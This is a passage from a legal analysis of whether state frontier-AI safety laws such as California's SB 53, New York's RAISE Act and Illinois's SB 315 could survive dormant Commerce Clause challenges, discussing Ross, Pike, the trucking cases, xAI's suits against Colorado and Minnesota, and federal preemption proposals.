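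Frazier argues that training a frontier model takes months and developers cannot do it separately for each state, so a state rule that changes training changes the model for everyone. This is a good objection to SB 1047, but it is weaker against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which do not tell developers how to train their models. Frazier concedes that courts and scholars disagree about which part of the Constitution forbids extraterritorial laws.

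In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) proposes a way around *Ross*. Courts would strike down state laws that close off national markets, fragment a subject that needs one national rule, or impede federal initiatives. He bases the idea on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which the Supreme Court sided with a man after Washington State refused to let him run a bus line to Oregon. But he presents the doctrine as a new synthesis that other scholars still need to test.

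### Keeping a model out of one state

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, unlike pork producers, often cannot withdraw from a state whose rules they dislike. Users can easily get around a geographic block, and a developer might be liable in New York even if it had banned the use of its model there.

In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal district court accepted a similar argument about the internet in general and struck down a New York law on distributing sexual material to minors online. Publishers could not tell which visitors were in New York, so they could comply only by changing what people saw in every state. The court concluded that New York was imposing its policy beyond its borders and burdening interstate commerce too heavily.

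*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay, argues that technology has undermined *Pataki*. It relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The Court recognised that the internet had changed a great deal since its earlier decisions on online speech. Companies can now locate users and vary what they offer by state, so a burden that looked excessive when *Pataki* was decided in 1997 may be minor today.

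*Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it does not settle how a court should measure a burden on commerce. Mezzina gave a more direct example, CNN's Commerce Clause challenge to a California law requiring captions on its online videos. California answered that CNN could detect visitors from the state and show captions only to them. Mezzina cited the case as a sign that courts had become more willing to allow state regulation of websites as geolocation improved.

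Geolocation also works well for AI models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can refuse connections from New York, even if some users disguise their location. But the RAISE Act has no exception for a developer that tries to keep its model out of New York and fails. Read literally, SB 53 imposes its duties whether or not a developer has users in California, so blocking them would not help. To rely on a developer's freedom to leave the California market, a court would have to read SB 53 more narrowly.

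### Complying in several states at once

Perault and Ramaswamy point out that a developer cannot limit a safety assessment to one state the way a pork producer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the California market. A developer that published a statement only about risks in one state would probably violate the law. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that AI companies already customise their products for different jurisdictions. They can vary features and access, but that does not mean they can train a separate model for each state.

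A developer can publish one framework on its website to meet all three states' disclosure laws, since the statutes list the same ten subjects for it to cover. Each state also accepts a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, in place of a separate transparency report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template.

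The laws differ from state to state. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risk. Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Developers must renew their filings every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Each state also has its own agency to receive incident reports. Levi and colleagues call the result an "emerging patchwork".

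The three state laws form an inconvenient patchwork, but a company can comply with all of them. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will normally also meet California's 15-day deadline. All three laws provide for accepting compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, although Illinois also requires equivalent audits. Challengers can fairly argue that the strictest state ends up setting the standard for everyone, but *Ross* makes it hard to win on that ground alone. They would have a better case if one state required what another prohibited, such as publishing information that the other state ordered companies to keep secret.

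### Who pays for compliance

Pork producers could pass some of their costs on to Californian shoppers. Perault and Ramaswamy say AI companies often cannot do the same, because leading developers offer free versions of their models, so there is "simply no price to raise". They acknowledge that judges might treat free access as a business choice that the Constitution does not protect. But they argue that if compliance costs led a company to end free access, a New York law could deprive people throughout the country of it.

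Perault and Ramaswamy are mainly concerned about startups, which may not have a single in-house lawyer. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones. The revenue threshold addresses most of this concern, because a company that takes in more than $500 million a year has some way to cover the cost of compliance, even if many of its users pay nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy themselves say that large firms can absorb such costs more easily.

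Part of their argument still holds. Because developers often charge the same price nationwide, customers in Ohio may help pay for compliance with a law that only Californians chose.

The size of the cost also matters, and Perault and Ramaswamy do not estimate what the RAISE Act would cost a developer. The pork producers lost even though they alleged far higher costs than reports, filings and an annual audit seem likely to impose.

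### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot block users in New York or recall the copies they have made. Kedem and Mezzina both identified open-weight models as a problem for state regulation. The RAISE Act may apply to such a model just because someone other than the developer runs it in New York.

This undermines an important part of the states' defence. An open-weight developer cannot separate its supply by state or leave one state's market. The pork producers in *Ross* had those options, which counted against them. The developer also resembles the producers Chief Justice Roberts was most concerned about, who were affected by California's rules but did not want to sell there.

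New York could respond that developers choose to publish their weights, and that the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred way of doing business. Perault and Ramaswamy answer that both the Biden and Trump administrations supported open models. They fear that liability in a few states would push developers, especially small ones, toward closed models. If that happened widely, people across the country would lose access to models they could run and modify themselves. That loss looks more like harm to the national market than the higher costs in *Ross* did.

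SB 1047 might have led some developers not to publish their models' weights, since they could not control what others did with them. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the developer also had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, and could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that they would. Perault and Ramaswamy saw a similar danger in the original RAISE Act, under which a company in Washington State might have been unable to release a model because of how someone used it in New York.

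The amended Act, SB 53 and SB 315 contain no such ban. Under all three, publishing the weights of a covered model counts as deploying it, so the developer must publish a transparency report. A developer with revenue above $500 million must also meet the framework requirement and other duties for large developers. Developers do not have to track or control every copy. Most of the laws' duties apply only to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so, contrary to Perault and Ramaswamy's fear, the laws do not cover every open-weight developer.

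An open-weight developer can therefore make a strong case that it has no practical way to avoid these laws. It would have more trouble showing that a published report and some state filings substantially burden the national market. That could change if a state again made developers responsible for what other people do with their models.

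## How would a court weigh the safety benefits, and what have the first lawsuits shown?

A court would probably accept that preventing AI catastrophes is a legitimate aim. It would then uphold a frontier-AI law unless the challenger proved that the safety benefits were illusory or far smaller than the burden on interstate commerce. Neither side has good evidence about those benefits, which favours the states because the challenger has to prove its case. The first lawsuits have not settled the question. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought a Pike claim against Colorado in April 2026, but the state replaced the law before a court ruled on it.

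### Does paperwork make anyone safer?

Perault and Ramaswamy argued in 2025 that state proposals such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to make residents much safer. Bullock replied that this is a policy judgment and that New York's legislature, which passed the bill by an overwhelming majority, evidently disagreed. He doubts that any federal court would replace the legislature's judgment with its own.

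Bullock supports this with a passage from *Ross* in which Justice Gorsuch wrote that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives". Only three justices endorsed that part of the opinion. Bullock's prediction may still be right, but *Ross* does not exempt a state's safety claims from examination.

The objection is also stronger against SB 53, which leaves release decisions to the developer, than it would have been against SB 1047. Major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so SB 53 places little additional burden on them, but a challenger can argue that it also achieves little.

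California could answer that a company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes. SB 53 makes the published framework enforceable, although the developer may still rewrite it. Incident reports could also alert officials to a danger that a company would rather not disclose. These benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

### Mudguards and long trucks

Despite the remark in *Pike* about local safety rules, the Supreme Court has struck down safety laws that applied to local and out-of-state businesses alike. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, although at least 45 states allowed straight ones and Arkansas required them. A truck crossing both Illinois and Arkansas had to stop for hours to change its mudguards. The trial court found that the curved guards were no better than straight ones and created new hazards, such as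 trapping heat around the brakes. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the cost of fitting the curved guards would not alone have invalidated the law, and described cases like this one as "few in number".

*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) concerned Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double-trailer trucks, which neighbouring states allowed. Trucking companies had to use shorter vehicles or drive around Iowa, which cost them about $12.6 million a year. After a 14-day trial, the district court found that the banned trucks were as safe as the 55-foot trucks Iowa permitted. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for four justices, said that courts should not second-guess a legislature's judgment about safety unless the claimed benefit is "illusory", and concluded that Iowa's was. Two more justices voted against Iowa because they thought its real aim was to discourage through traffic.

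In both cases, the courts tested the state's safety claims against evidence. Calling a law a safety measure therefore does not protect it, and its "putative" benefits are not simply whatever the state says they are. But an AI developer would struggle to match the trucking companies' evidence. Long trucks and straight mudguards had been on the road for years, so experts could compare their safety. A developer would have to show that published safety plans and incident reports do almost nothing to prevent a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

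The burdens were different too. Illinois and Arkansas had made it impossible for one truck to comply with both states' rules, while a developer can comply with all three frontier-AI laws. *Ross* also treats trucks and trains as a special concern of the dormant Commerce Clause. A developer could argue that the internet now carries commerce as highways do, but requiring a report does not stop a model from crossing state lines.

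### Whose safety counts?

Under the Pike test, courts weigh a law's "local" benefits, but the disasters these laws address, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would also harm people in other states. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*, the 1982 case about Illinois's takeover law, the Supreme Court held that Illinois had no legitimate interest in protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere, so to that extent there was "nothing to be weighed in the balance". By the same logic, New York could not count lives saved in Ohio as a benefit of the RAISE Act, even though the act's sponsor spoke of protecting the world.

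New York could still count the lives its law would save within the state, because nothing in *Edgar* prevents a state from protecting its own residents against a danger they share with everyone else. But a court would weigh the nationwide burden against the benefit to one state, so a law might fail the test even though its benefits to the whole country exceeded its burdens. Defenders of the doctrine would say that this is a good reason to leave national dangers to Congress.

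States that legislate later also gain less. Once California requires a developer to publish its safety framework online, New Yorkers can read it as easily as Californians. New York still gains its own power to enforce the duty and faster incident reports, and Illinois adds outside audits. In *Pike*, Arizona's interest looked weaker because California already had a virtually identical statute. A challenger could use that reasoning against the second and third frontier-AI laws, but not the first.

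### The evidence gap

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges rarely have systematic data on a law's costs or benefits. The Court in *Pike* called Arizona's interest "minimal" without explaining how to measure it. The Court also hasn't said how far costs must exceed benefits to be "clearly" excessive. Ramaswamy and Perault ask whether $2 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be enough, or $3, or $4.

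Ramaswamy and Perault quote two unnamed legal scholars as saying that federal courts cannot do this analysis rigorously "absent a sea change" in how they approach such cases. Justice Gorsuch concluded that judges should stay out of it, but Ramaswamy and Perault want to give judges better evidence. Under their proposal, every state AI bill would come with an estimate of its costs, evidence of the harm it addresses and an account of less burdensome alternatives. Officials would then review the law every six to twelve months. The federal office that reviews the costs and benefits of national regulations would also study state laws, and companies could report their compliance costs anonymously.

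Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups and opposes many of these laws, but it acknowledges that poor evidence can hurt either side. Courts may uphold costly laws that do little good, or strike down useful ones because the state kept no record of why it needed them. This acknowledgment weakens the firm's earlier argument that the RAISE Act achieves little, since nobody can be confident of that if the data to judge a state AI law's effects is missing.

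Colorado is a recent example of the gap. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses. But the Chamber represents those businesses, which presumably know more about their own costs than Colorado does. A company bringing a Pike claim would have to produce such figures itself.

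The frontier-AI laws may themselves produce some evidence of their benefits. Incident reports could show how often dangerous failures occur, and Illinois's audits could show whether companies follow their plans. But a challenger who sues early will reach court before much of this information exists.

### An invented example

As an example with invented figures, suppose that a frontier-AI law costs developers $20 million a year and that the whole cost counts as a burden on interstate commerce. The law's yearly benefit is the reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss the catastrophe would cause in the state. To break even, the law would have to cut that chance by 2 percentage points if the loss would be $1 billion, but by only 0.02 points if it would be $100 billion.

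A law whose costs slightly exceed its benefits would still survive, because a court can strike it down only if the costs are *clearly* excessive. The Supreme Court has never expressed this standard as a ratio, but the table shows what different ratios would mean.

| Costs a court would tolerate | Smallest cut in yearly risk that saves the law: $1 billion loss | Smallest cut in yearly risk that saves the law: $100 billion loss |
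|---|---|---|
| Equal to benefits | 2 percentage points | 0.02 points |
| Twice the benefits | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Four times the benefits | 0.5 points | 0.005 points |

A judge could not check these inputs. Developers could document the $20 million, though they would have a reason to exaggerate it. We have no series of past AI catastrophes to calculate a yearly probability from, and even a complete record would hardly help with numbers this small. A cut of 0.02 percentage points prevents one catastrophe every 5,000 years on average, and a cut of 0.005 points prevents one every 20,000 years. Experts who agreed about everything else could easily disagree about which of these cuts a published safety framework achieves.

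The answer also depends on whether a court counts only in-state losses. If the $100 billion were a national loss spread evenly by population, California's share would be about $12 billion and Illinois's about $4 billion. To break even, California's law would have to cut the risk by about 0.17 percentage points and Illinois's by about 0.5, so the same law would be easier to defend in a large state than in a small one.

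Since the challenger must prove that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits, a judge who cannot tell which row of the table applies should uphold the law. The Supreme Court has also let states act before the science is settled. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), it upheld Maine's ban on importing live baitfish, which might have carried parasites. The ban openly discriminated against other states, so it faced a much stricter test than Pike. But Maine had used expert testimony to persuade the trial court that the danger was real and that the state had no good way to inspect the fish. A state defending a frontier-AI law would be wise to present expert testimony too.

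### The executive order and the Task Force

The Trump administration has taken the challengers' side. A draft executive order that leaked in November 2025 criticised SB 53 by name and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. According to Bullock, the order that President Trump signed on 11 December dropped both passages, though it still criticised Colorado's AI Act. Bullock thought the change made a federal attack on SB 53 "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain". The draft's wording would have directly challenged the safety benefits that a court weighs under the Pike test, but an executive order would not have bound a court on that point.

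On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that the signed order had called for. The Task Force may rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, preemption, or any other ground for finding a state law unlawful. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that other agencies had missed their deadlines. By late June, the Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws, which was due in March. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for that list before considering a federal disclosure standard that could displace state ones.

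Such a disclosure standard would threaten SB 53 more directly than a Pike claim does, if the commission has the power to issue it. Jung also thinks lawsuits are a slow way to stop states from regulating AI, because each suit deals with one law and the challenger has to prove it unconstitutional.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

The Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205, required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It was not a frontier-AI law. xAI sued over the law in federal court on 9 April 2026, before it was due to take effect in June.

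xAI made two separate claims under the Commerce Clause, according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026), one about extraterritorial regulation and one about an undue burden. On the first, xAI objected that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere. The company has its headquarters in California and no offices in Colorado, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes. Its undue-burden claim was a Pike claim. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI called the benefits speculative and said it might have to retrain its models for the whole country. It also made free-speech, vagueness and equal-protection claims.

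The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April but argued only that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause, by pushing companies to discriminate in order to even out results between groups. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, point out that the department's complaint did not mention the law's effects on other states. This omission is notable because the executive order had listed the Commerce Clause as a ground for suing, but the department may just have preferred a different argument against a law about discrimination. An equal protection argument would be little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which have nothing to do with race or sex.

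On the same day, xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to pause the case. Weiser said he would not enforce the law, or any replacement, until he finished writing rules for it, according to StateScoop. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed to the pause and protected companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado had agreed to the pause, and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though Jung describes the episode as the Task Force's first legal victory.

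Governor Jared Polis then signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It requires notices, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change might make some or all of xAI's claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. xAI could avoid that by amending its complaint to challenge the new law, but its Pike claim would probably be weaker because a company can give notices and keep records without retraining a model.

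Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the litigation was continuing in the autumn and that the state still could not enforce the law. This suggests the court had not yet ruled on an injunction, because the pause ends two weeks after such a ruling. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The Minnesota and California suits

xAI's suit against Minnesota does not appear to raise the Commerce Clause. The company sued on 27 July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech claims. The Justice Department supported xAI in August with a filing that cited the December executive order. It argued that Minnesota's definitions were broader than those in federal law and warned states against measures that hinder "national and economic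 security", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

A federal judge refused to block the Minnesota law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. The judge did not consider whether the free-speech claims were likely to succeed. xAI appealed, and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that a federal appeals court has put the law on hold. The judge's reasoning about delay could still matter for frontier-AI laws. A developer that has complied with SB 53 since January 2026 would find it hard to claim that it urgently needs an injunction. Delay could also weaken a challenge to New York's RAISE Act, which the state finished amending in March 2026.

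xAI's suit over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, rests on free speech, property rights and vagueness, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A broad free-speech ruling from the Ninth Circuit could nonetheless endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could make the Pike question irrelevant by displacing these laws or by expressly authorising them. In March 2026 the White House asked it to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Jung describes several proposals that members had put forward by June:

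- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models specifically. States could still regulate how companies release and use models, and could still apply their general laws to AI.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override state laws that conflict with it.
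- Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell's Future of AI Innovation Act would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary standards. Jung thinks this could displace state law by implication, but voluntary standards seem a weak basis for that.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft bears most directly on frontier-AI laws. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would probably displace the duties that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 impose on training a model. Their requirements that developers publish reports when they release a model might survive, because the draft leaves "deployment" to the states. The draft immediately met opposition, including from the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy.

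A federal law that only preserved state rules might not give them the clear authorisation they need to escape a Pike claim. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the state relied on a clause in the Federal Power Act that preserved its authority over exported electricity. The Supreme Court held that the clause only preserved existing state powers and did not permit the state to burden interstate commerce.
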